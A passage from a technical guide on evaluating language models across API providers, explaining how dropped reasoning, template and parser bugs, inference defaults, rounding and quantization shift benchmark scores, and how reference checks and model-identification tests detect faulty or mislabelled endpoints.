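Tau² is a later version of tau-bench. The effect on SWE-bench Verified is small, plausibly because in software repair the edited files and test results remain as a record of what the model has worked out. In a customer-service conversation, much of that exists only in the model's reasoning.

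The 23-point difference Epoch AI describes between MiniMax's own API implementation and standard Chat Completions depends on what the evaluator's program sends back, although Epoch AI's wording suggests that MiniMax's servers are responsible. MiniMax also offers its own Chat Completions-style API, with an added field called reasoning_details that the program must send back to keep the model's reasoning. MiniMax's other API follows Anthropic's format and requires the program to send back the model's complete output, including its thinking blocks.

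MiniMax has a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it recommends its own API in the same post. But the direction of the effect is credible because it matches OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result described earlier. OpenAI also says that low public scores had surprised it before, and that the cause turned out to be software that dropped the reasoning.

The older Chat Completions format is no longer practical for agent tests of OpenAI's recent models. According to OpenAI, Chat Completions supports tool calls from GPT-5.4 on only when reasoning is off, and GPT-6 Astra requires the Responses API for any tool calls. With the Responses API, a program can continue a conversation by sending the previous response's ID, but this does not carry over that response's top-level instructions. Unless the program sends them again each time, the agent continues without them.

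Evaluators should therefore use the developer's native format for any benchmark with tools. Compatible versions can lack features. For example, Epoch AI mentions that Anthropic's Chat Completions endpoint offers only a subset of features. Libraries such as LiteLLM and Inspect AI save a lot of work by translating between formats, but it is worth checking in one log that the second request of a task still contains the reasoning from the first.

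### Whether the scaffold or the provider matters more

Epoch AI says that the scaffold has the biggest impact, and also that the provider does. These faults make the two statements easier to reconcile. Epoch AI is more careful in the summary at the top of the post than in the later sentences, writing that scaffolds have "a huge impact on agentic benchmarks" and that bugs and instabilities at providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors.

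Two competent evaluators who choose different scaffolds can get scores 10 points apart without making a mistake, because they are testing different agents. Most of the provider faults Epoch AI lists are failures that a careful evaluator would notice and rerun, or avoid by using another provider. Without these faults, scores from different providers should differ by much less than 40 points, although endpoints that return complete answers can still vary in quality. The provider is still the main risk when testing an open-weight model on a question-and-answer benchmark, because there is little or no scaffold.

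The MiniMax result could belong to either group. Dropped reasoning is a scaffold fault if the program discards a field that the API supplied, and a model access fault if the API never supplied it, but the score falls by the same amount in both cases.

### The developer's API or a third party

The developer's own API is the natural first choice for an open-weight model, because the developer knows how the model should run and has a strong interest in good scores. Epoch AI suggests that this API could serve as a reference for other endpoints.

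The main argument against using a developer's own API is that it may expose private benchmark questions. A private benchmark is useful only as long as its questions stay out of training data, and every test sends those questions to whoever runs the model. Epoch AI says that developers' own APIs often have weaker data security guarantees than third-party ones, so evaluators may not want to use them for private questions. Evaluators have fewer providers to choose from for closed models, but API settings still affect data security. For example, OpenAI's Responses API stores responses by default. Evaluators can turn this off, but they must then send the encrypted reasoning back with each request to avoid losing it.

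When Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, it protected the questions in the usual way, by running the model on Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's API. The model did equally well on both services on public benchmarks, which gave some assurance that Fireworks ran it properly. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be with all 290 problems (√(290/100)). Sampling was still better than running every problem and counting errors as wrong answers, because a random sample makes the score less precise but doesn't systematically lower it.

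Provider choice can bias comparisons between open-weight and closed models. On a private benchmark, closed models run on their developers' APIs, while open-weight models often run on third-party endpoints. Any fault at those endpoints lowers only the open-weight scores, so the gap looks wider than it is.

For a public benchmark, it makes sense to start with the developer's API. For a private one, the evaluator needs a third-party provider that promises not to keep the questions, and should first compare it with the developer's API on a public benchmark, as Epoch AI did. Anyone using an aggregator should also specify the provider. OpenRouter lists scores for its default routing separately from scores for individual providers, because default routing can send different questions in the same run to different companies. The resulting score reflects a mix of endpoints that may change the next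 day.

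## Why complete answers from the same weights can differ

Two endpoints can run the same published weights, answer every request in full, and still get different scores. Epoch AI groups most of the causes under "deployment", the last stage on its list, and gives hardly any figures for them. Other groups have since measured several of these causes.

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather and the evaluator's program offers the model a search tool. The request then goes through five steps:

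1. The chat template turns the messages and the list of tools into one long text, with markers that show who wrote what. A missing marker gives the model a conversation in a form it never saw in training.
2. The tokenizer converts this text to numbers, one for each token. Some software adds an extra token at the start.
3. The inference engine uses the weights to calculate a score for every possible next token. The scores depend slightly on numerical precision and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.
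4. The engine picks a token according to the temperature and other settings, whose defaults differ from one engine to another.
5. When the answer is finished, a parser looks for a tool call in the text and converts it to the structured form that the evaluator's program expects. If the parser can't read a valid call, the call is lost.

None of these faults has to produce an error message.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

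vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran Kimi K2 0905 Instruct, one of the models in Epoch AI's provider test, on the vLLM engine. The developer used a test from Moonshot AI, the model's creator, with 4,000 requests. It counts how many tool calls the model makes and how many of them have the required format.

| Run | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
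| Moonshot AI's own API | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The first bug was in the chat template. A prompt for Kimi K2 should end with markers that open the assistant's turn, which the template adds only if the engine passes it a certain parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passed only parameters that the template function named explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. The developer found the bug by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a simpler endpoint, which made most failures disappear.

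The second bug affected conversations with earlier tool calls. A message that contains only a tool call has empty text. vLLM converted this empty text to a list with one empty item. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's code into the prompt.

The third bug was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2 is supposed to label each tool call with an ID such as "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote only "search:2". The parser discarded the whole call if the ID had no full stop. The model tended to get the ID wrong when earlier messages contained IDs in another format. Moonshot AI's API avoids the problem by renaming old IDs before the model reads them. Fixing the first two bugs also made wrong IDs less common, so errors in the prompt had caused some of them.

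The post reports totals only for before and after the fixes, so the share of each bug is unknown, although the first was clearly the largest. (Its text gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls for the last run, slightly different from the results table.)

After the fixes, the model attempted about as many tool calls as on the official API, but almost a quarter were invalid. Some were for tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot AI's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tool names the model can write to those in the request. vLLM had no such component at the time. The official result therefore reflects both the model and Moonshot AI's extra software, so a provider that runs the published weights without bugs could still score lower.

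### Start tokens and default settings

Scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests can also depend on the inference engine, the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on the same type of GPU, at temperature 0 and one request at a time. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematical word problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

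Two hidden behaviors of Ollama explain most of this gap. It added a start-of-text token to a prompt that was already complete, and removing it raised the score to 69.2%. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This hurts arithmetic because a worked solution has to repeat numbers from line to line. Switching off the penalty alone raised the score to 73.5%. The two gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap.

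Another engine, LMDeploy, also added a start token. Removing the token raised LMDeploy's score from 73.5% to 78.2%, which put every engine except Ollama between 78.2% and 78.5%. The paper's headline figure of 16.6 points therefore comes mostly from an extra token and one default setting, both of which an evaluator can correct.

### How rounding changes an answer

The small differences that remain come largely from arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Many engines calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example:

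- 0.0016 + 0.0027 is 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 is 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

A model computes each token's score from a very large number of such sums. The rounding errors usually don't change which token scores highest, because one is well ahead of the others, but they can when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another run of the same question. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

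A single rounding step could account for the first run's whole preference for "know". A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its raw score, and 49.75 / 43.91 ≈ 1.13 ≈ *e*^0.125, so the two tokens' raw scores differed by about 0.125. For scores between 16 and 32, that is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers.

The order of addition changes because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the engine may split a sum between them and then combine the parts. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the evaluator can't see or control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic.

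Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3 235B, another model from Epoch AI's provider test, and got 80 different answers, according to its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower, taking 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model for work that normally took 26. They also don't make results match across different types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

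The effect on scores depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and 1.0 on MATH500. AIME has 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500.

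Rounding also doesn't consistently raise or lower scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) repeated an identical run of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. The grade changed on 1.3% of them, but the total score moved by 0.02 points. On a different type of GPU, the grade changed on 2.7% of questions and the score moved by 0.14 points.

This helps interpret the smaller effects that Pape and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond. One score rose 3.5 points when they switched off Ollama's prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations, and another fell 3.5 points when they changed how LMDeploy chooses between tied tokens. Each is a net change of 7 questions out of 198. Their table lists deviations of 0.00 for these scores because the 12 repeated runs all gave the same result, but that doesn't make the scores precise. By the formula given earlier, a single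 score at this level has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The difference between two runs on the same questions has about the same standard error if the variance splits evenly, as assumed earlier, so both changes could easily be chance.

### Three small models in five frameworks

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared frameworks on many more questions but with much smaller models. The study ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. The baseline was a direct call to Hugging Face's library. The table shows how far the other four frameworks differed from this baseline on average at temperature 0, in points on a 0-to-100 scale. The number in brackets is how many of 11 measures differed significantly.

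| Model | Hugging Face pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 (0) | 4.9 (6) | 0.1 (0) | 5.5 (9) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 (0) | 0.2 (2) | 0.0 (0) | 1.0 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 (0) | 0.9 (8) | 2.5 (10) | 1.1 (7) |

LangChain used the same engine and weights as the reference, so its 4.9-point difference for Llama must come from how it handled the prompt. Ollama's differences are harder to explain because it used its own template, tokenizer and converted copy of the weights.

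A repetition penalty is a more likely cause of vLLM's 2.5-point difference for Qwen than the paper's explanation, rounding in vLLM's GPU routines. The settings listed for this mode don't include a repetition penalty, and the default for Qwen is 1.1 in Hugging Face but 1.0 in vLLM. For Llama and Gemma, both frameworks default to 1.0, and vLLM matched the reference almost exactly. In another part of the study, where all frameworks used 1.1, the average difference for Qwen on the factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7, even though the answers involved random sampling.

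The study's best-known figure is that the framework accounts for roughly 39% of the variability. Masoudian and colleagues compared four generation modes: temperature 0, random sampling with matched settings, each framework's defaults with a common output cap of 256 tokens, and each framework's defaults for everything. For each model and benchmark, they calculated the variance of the scores across the five frameworks. This variance averaged 0.00074 at temperature 0 and 0.00190 with full defaults, and the 39% is the first average divided by the second.

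So the figure does not mean that 39% of a score depends on the framework. The standard deviations behind it are small, 1.7 points at temperature 0 and 2.6 with the defaults. The defaults are also an odd basis for comparison, because vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and Hugging Face after 20, while Ollama had no limit. The paper says the split is not exactly causal. If the repetition penalty differed at temperature 0, settings also account for some of the 39%.

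These numbers may not apply to the models that providers sell. The choice of framework had little effect on Gemma and a large effect on Llama, so the average of three models is a poor guide to a fourth. The study used one consumer GPU and mostly short answers, with no mathematics, code or agent tasks. In tests by Pape and colleagues, Qwen3 30B's score varied across engines by only 0.1 points on GSM8K but by 5.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, which has far fewer questions. Neither study covers models with hundreds of billions of parameters spread over many GPUs.

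### Quantization

Some providers change the weights by storing them with fewer bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. The smaller version fits on one 80 GB GPU instead of two.

A common method divides the weights into small groups and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70 and the software uses 4 bits for whole numbers from −7 to 7. One step is then 0.10, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 3 steps, or 0.30. With 8 bits and numbers from −127 to 127, a step is about 0.0055 and the same weight becomes 0.342. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest were 2.80, a 4-bit step would be 0.40, and every weight between −0.20 and 0.20 would become zero.

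The table shows how much this reduces accuracy. INT formats store whole numbers, as in the example, while FP8 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 store floating-point numbers in 8 and 4 bits respectively. The first seven rows come from Kübler and colleagues and the last two from *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026).

| Model | Format | Test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
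| Llama 3.1 8B | FP8 | Six benchmarks | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | INT4 weights | Six benchmarks | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original weights, FP8 cache | Six benchmarks | 0.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | FP8 | Six benchmarks | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | INT4 weights | Six benchmarks | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | FP8 | Five benchmarks | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | INT8 | Five benchmarks | 0.6 |
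| Llama Nemotron Ultra 253B | NVFP4 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | NVFP4, compared with FP8 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.5 |

The cache in the third row holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. A provider can store it in 8 bits while truthfully advertising 16-bit weights, so users can't infer the cache's precision from that description.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that quantization lowered scores by at most 3.1 points in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and that the confidence intervals before and after quantization always overlapped. This overlap is weak evidence that nothing changed. Both versions answered the same questions, so a paired comparison of the kind described earlier can detect smaller changes. Kübler and colleagues could detect a loss of 0.3 points this way.

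They also found that the 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 points. This result is not in the table because quantization probably did not cause the loss. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same file in another engine, which pointed to a bug in vLLM. Evaluators who see a loss that large should suspect the software first.

The number of bits alone is a poor guide to quality. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct conversion to NVFP4 that noticeably harmed the model, while the final 4-bit versions lost very little. In the INT4 version, the developers kept the last 10 layers at 8 bits. And gpt-oss, which Epoch AI tested across providers, was released with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so a provider serving it at 4 bits may not have reduced its precision.

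### Finding the cause

When an endpoint gives complete answers but a low score, the evaluator should first compare the exact input tokens, because a malformed prompt can cause errors at every later stage, as it did with Kimi K2's tool-call IDs. Evaluators who run the model on their own machines can print the token IDs and check them against the developer's template. Commercial providers rarely reveal the IDs, but most APIs report the number of input tokens. If two endpoints report 412 and 413 for the same question, one of them may have added a start token.

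Temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and output cap can have different defaults even in two programs that run the same file, so it is safest to send all four values with each request.

The parser is easy to test because the evaluator can apply a different one to saved answers without running the model again. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three programs for extracting the final number to the same set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and got scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. For an agent benchmark, the evaluator can similarly search the raw output for tool calls that never reached the scaffold.

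Precision is the last thing to test, because testing it requires a second copy of the model at the original precision and enough questions to detect a loss of a point or two. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, which is rarely enough.

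## Checking a provider against a reference

A score of 50% from an endpoint is hard to judge unless the evaluator knows what the same weights score when they run correctly. Evaluators can find out by running the same tasks on a reference, a copy of the model that they have good reason to trust. The procedure has five steps:

1. Get access to a reference, which can be the developer's own API or a self-run copy of the official weights.
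2. Run the same tasks on the reference and the endpoint, with the same prompts, tools, temperature and reasoning effort.
3. Calculate the difference, with an interval that covers the uncertainty in both scores.
4. If the endpoint scores lower, look in its logs for cut-off answers, lost tool calls and the other faults described earlier.
5. Repeat the comparison later, because providers change their software.

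The developer's API is the cheaper reference, but it may include extra software that the published weights lack, as Moonshot AI's does. A self-run copy of the weights avoids this but needs expensive hardware. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs for its reference copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 16 GB200s for Meta's Muse Spark Open. A self-run copy can also have bugs. For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to fix the inference engine's tool-call parser.

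The third step requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores, because they can differ significantly even when their own intervals overlap. For example, if an endpoint scores 50% and the reference 56%, each with a 95% interval of 3.5 points either way, the intervals overlap between 52.5% and 53.5%. But the interval for the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points either way, so the true gap is probably between 1 and 11 points.

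### Moonshot AI's Kimi Vendor Verifier

Some developers publish a test kit for their own models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which the company released with Kimi K2.6. Users had been reporting odd benchmark scores since the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot AI locked the temperature and top-p in its own API's thinking mode. It then found that third-party APIs still often gave different results from Moonshot AI's own.

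The kit has six checks:

| Check | What it runs | Faults it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with permitted and forbidden settings | An endpoint that lets users change settings the model depends on |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, for about five minutes | Broken image input |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in how the endpoint prepares images for the model |
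| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics with very long answers | Cache bugs and quantization damage that short answers hide |
| K2VV ToolCall | Requests that offer the model tools | Missing, unnecessary or malformed tool calls |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | Faults that appear only in a full agent task |

Outsiders can run only the first five, because Moonshot AI has not released the SWE-bench check, which depends on a special test environment.

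An endpoint has to pass pre-verification before the benchmarks start. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a page in a testing library's documentation, explains that the endpoint must reject any non-default value for temperature, top-p and three other settings. An endpoint that accepts other values fails, even if it runs the model perfectly at the defaults. So failing this check means that users can easily run the model with the wrong settings, not that the model is faulty.

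Moonshot AI publishes its own API's benchmark scores as targets: 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025. The AIME score is an average over 32 runs with an output cap of 98,304 tokens. The test has 30 problems, so the official API gave 960 answers and got only about 15 wrong. A fault that spoiled one long answer in 20 would add nearly 50 wrong answers, an increase that would be easy to see.

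Moonshot AI took about 15 hours to run the whole kit, one check after another, on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. Someone testing a commercial endpoint doesn't need the GPUs but has to pay for the tokens.

### How the kit scores tool calls

The tool-call check grew out of the 4,000-request test that exposed the vLLM bugs described earlier. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls in the required format. Trigger similarity measures whether the endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. If the endpoint calls a tool on *E* requests, the official API on *O*, and both on *B*, then:

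trigger similarity = 2*B* / (*E* + *O*)

Statisticians call this an F1 score. Even a perfect endpoint will not reach 100%, because the model's decisions are partly random. When Moonshot AI ran its own API repeatedly, the F1 score between runs was only about 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks a little lower, at 73% and 80%.

A provider can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In the November 2025 results for K2 0905, all 1,042 of Groq's tool calls had the right format, but its trigger similarity was only 69.5%, so it often differed from the official API on when to call a tool. Together passed on trigger similarity, but 28% of its calls were malformed. Moonshot AI recommends that providers restrict the model's output to text that fits the required format, which would prevent most malformed calls.

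Trigger similarity also looks better than it should when an endpoint calls tools too often, and the number of calls shows this problem much more clearly. For K2 Thinking, the official API called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests. An endpoint that called a tool on every request would still score 2 × 1,958 / (4,000 + 1,958), or 66%. Chutes made 3,657 calls and scored 68.1%, which implies that it matched about 1,910 of the official API's calls and made about 1,750 that the official API did not.

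Neither measure checks whether a call was useful, so a search for the wrong thing passes if its format is right. An endpoint also loses points when it makes a better decision than the official API, because the model's developer sets the standard. That is reasonable for finding faults, but the developer, Moonshot AI, also sells access to the model, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) advertises the official API alongside the results. Other people can at least check the scoring, because half of the requests are public and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* provides a separate program that runs them.

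### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

An independent tester can use the same method to compare providers of many models. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August with three models: GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference. Version 1.1, published on 9 November, covers 103 endpoints of six models, measured between 8 October and 4 November.

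The index combines three tests:

- **BFCL-500:** 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times.
- **HLE-250:** 250 very hard academic questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, run ten times.
- **AA-LCR-25:** 25 questions about long documents, with about 100,000 tokens of input each, run 25 times.

Artificial Analysis chose difficult subsets of larger benchmarks for all three. It uses the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that each endpoint supports. These choices make faults easier to find, but someone who sends short, easy requests will probably notice smaller differences between providers.

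The index divides the endpoint's score on each test by the reference's score and averages the three ratios:

index = 100 × ( *b*/*b*₀ + *h*/*h*₀ + *l*/*l*₀ ) / 3

Here *b*, *h* and *l* are the endpoint's scores on the three tests, and *b*₀, *h*₀ and *l*₀ are the reference's. Suppose an endpoint matches the reference on two tests but scores 24.8% on HLE-250, where the reference scores 63.6%. The HLE-250 ratio is 24.8 / 63.6 ≈ 0.39, so the index is 100 × (0.39 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 80.

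An index of 80 understates this endpoint's loss on hard questions, where it gets fewer than half as many right as it should. An endpoint that got none of them right would still have an index of 67 if it matched the reference on the other two scores. Anyone choosing an endpoint for a particular benchmark should therefore look at the three scores separately.

Because the index uses ratios, a lost point also lowers it more when the reference score is low. A drop from 37% to 22% on one test lowers the index by 13.5, while a 15-point drop from 63.6% lowers it by only 8.

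Each index value has a 95% interval based on how much scores vary between repeated runs of the endpoint and of the reference. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole interval is under 100. Version 1.1 raised the number of runs on the long-document test from 10 to 25, which narrowed the average interval for that test from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The average interval for the whole index is now ±4.3 points, so an endpoint that is really 3 points worse than the reference will often count as in line with it.

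| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Of the 103 endpoints, 24 were below the reference. If every endpoint were perfect, only two or three would be expected there by chance, because 2.5% of 95% intervals fall entirely below the true value. But all endpoints of a model share one reference, so if that reference happened to score a little too high, they would all look slightly worse than they are.

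About three quarters of endpoints served their model properly in late 2026, as far as these tests could detect, but choosing one at random was still risky for some models. The two GLM models accounted for 15 of the 24 low results.

The results also do not fit Epoch AI's view that providers serve new models worse than established ones. All 22 endpoints of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 matched the reference, although its name suggests a release on 17 October, within the testing period. Providers may have found it easier to serve because they already ran earlier DeepSeek models. But gpt-oss-120b was more than a year old, and nearly a third of its endpoints fell below the reference.

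### Why endpoints fell below the reference

Artificial Analysis sorts the causes into four groups.

**Output caps** lowered scores the most. On HLE-250, the GLM-5.3 reference scored 63.6%, while an endpoint capped at 16,384 tokens scored 7.6% and one capped at 32,000 scored 24.8%. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints capped at about 32,000 tokens cut off roughly half of their answers and scored 22.3% and 28.5%, compared with 55.4% for the reference. Evaluators can often avoid this problem by looking up an endpoint's output limit before they start.

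**Shorter reasoning** is harder to notice because the answers look complete, but you can detect it by comparing the average number of output tokens with the reference's. Two other GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same settings and scored 48.4% and 48.6%, about 7 points too low.

**Tool-call handling** lowered scores on BFCL-500. Two Muse Spark Open endpoints returned text values, such as booking IDs, as numbers, which would turn "0417" into 417. They scored 49.9% and 50.7%, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but were within 2 points of the reference on the other tests. Three GLM-5.3 endpoints lost 5 to 7 points through other errors, such as corrupting or dropping some parameter names.

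Some endpoints ended every request after a fixed time, and others stopped sending text before the model had finished. Both problems removed the longest answers.

Some cases fall outside these groups. On one GLM-5.3 endpoint, the model mostly repeated itself until it reached the output limit, and it scored 19.6% on HLE-250. Another endpoint scored below its reference on two tests with no visible cause.

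Low numerical precision is not among the four groups. The reference for GLM-5.3 Flash uses 8-bit weights, and all three endpoints that served the model with 4-bit weights were in line with it, at 97.2 to 104.2. A 4-bit endpoint of Muse Spark Open also matched its 16-bit reference, and Artificial Analysis reports that GLM-5.3 maintained its performance when served at 4 bits. These are few endpoints, and the tests could miss a loss of a few points. Still, on this evidence, evaluators have more reason to worry about output caps than about 4-bit weights.

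### Testing whether it is the right model

Running three benchmarks many times is expensive. Some cheaper checks test only whether an endpoint behaves like the advertised model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's choice of each token. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a model gives each of several possible answers.

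| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Typical amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR | Each token with the one a trusted copy would choose | The weights, a GPU, and a shared random seed or temperature 0 | 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights |
| Forty Questions | One-word answers with profiles of 94 models | Ordinary API access and the profiles | 96 questions, four times each |
| Ventor-QTest | Answers with the probabilities a reference gives them | A reference that reveals token probabilities; only text from the endpoint | 600 one-token answers and 20 texts of 500 tokens |

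**DiFR** checks a provider's tokens by reproducing the random numbers used to pick them. Many engines add a random number to each candidate token's raw score and pick the one with the highest total. These numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. Suppose two candidates have raw scores of 5.0 and 4.8, and at temperature 1 the seed adds 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model should write the second token. DiFR records a difference of zero if the endpoint wrote that token and 0.3 if it wrote the first.

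A trusted copy of the model can read the finished answer in one pass and calculate the scores at every position, which is much faster than generating the answer again. Even a correct endpoint will sometimes differ because of rounding, but Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched. They average the differences over many tokens and compare the result with what correctly configured copies produce. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, this method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

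The method is so sensitive that the evaluator has to decide which differences are acceptable. For one model, correct runs in Hugging Face's library differed from those in vLLM about as much as runs with an 8-bit cache did. An endpoint with a large DiFR value also won't necessarily score lower on a benchmark, as the 4-bit endpoints in Artificial Analysis' index show.

The full test works on few commercial endpoints, because the endpoint must accept a seed and use a known method of picking tokens. A test at temperature 0 needs no seed, so anyone can use it to check any open-weight model. But a dishonest provider could pass this check by running the model properly only at temperature 0.

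**Forty Questions** is much simpler. Each question asks for one word, such as a smell, a poet or a reptile. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats some distinctive ones. When most answer "lavender" for a smell, one may repeatedly answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground.

For each of 94 models, Parikh counted the answers to 96 such questions. The method then attributes a new set of answers to the model most likely to have given them. If a model gave an answer *n* times out of *N*, and the question has about *V* different answers across all models, the estimated probability is (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*). Suppose one model gave "petrichor" 6 times out of 8, another gave it 0 times out of 8, and *V* is 20. The estimates are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a new answer of "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. With 40 answers, the method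 picked the exact model 92.5% of the time.

Parikh used the method to audit endpoints on OpenRouter, at a total cost of $7.20. Of the 96 endpoints it could score, 92 gave answers closest to the model they claimed to serve. The other four show how differently a mismatch can turn out:

- An endpoint that claimed to serve Llama 4 Maverick was really serving Google's Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma in two of three replies, and it billed exactly the number of input tokens that Gemma would use for the same messages. The provider insisted that it was serving Llama and did not explain the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.
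- A Kimi K2.5 endpoint was probably serving the right model with reasoning switched off.
- Endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 remain unexplained. The Mistral one belongs to the model's own developer.

The Llama case could have spoiled benchmark results for anyone who relied on default routing. When Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a provider, OpenRouter routed four of them to the Gemma endpoint.

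A match in this test is only rough evidence of quality. Among the 92 matching endpoints, 18 still answered differently enough from other endpoints of the same model for a statistical test to detect the difference. The test also doesn't check output caps or tool calls, and it always picks one of the same 94 models, even if the endpoint serves a model outside that set. Extra instructions that a provider adds before the user's message can also lead to wrong matches. In Parikh's tests, a one-line system message lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

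### What Ventor-QTest found on GPQA-Diamond

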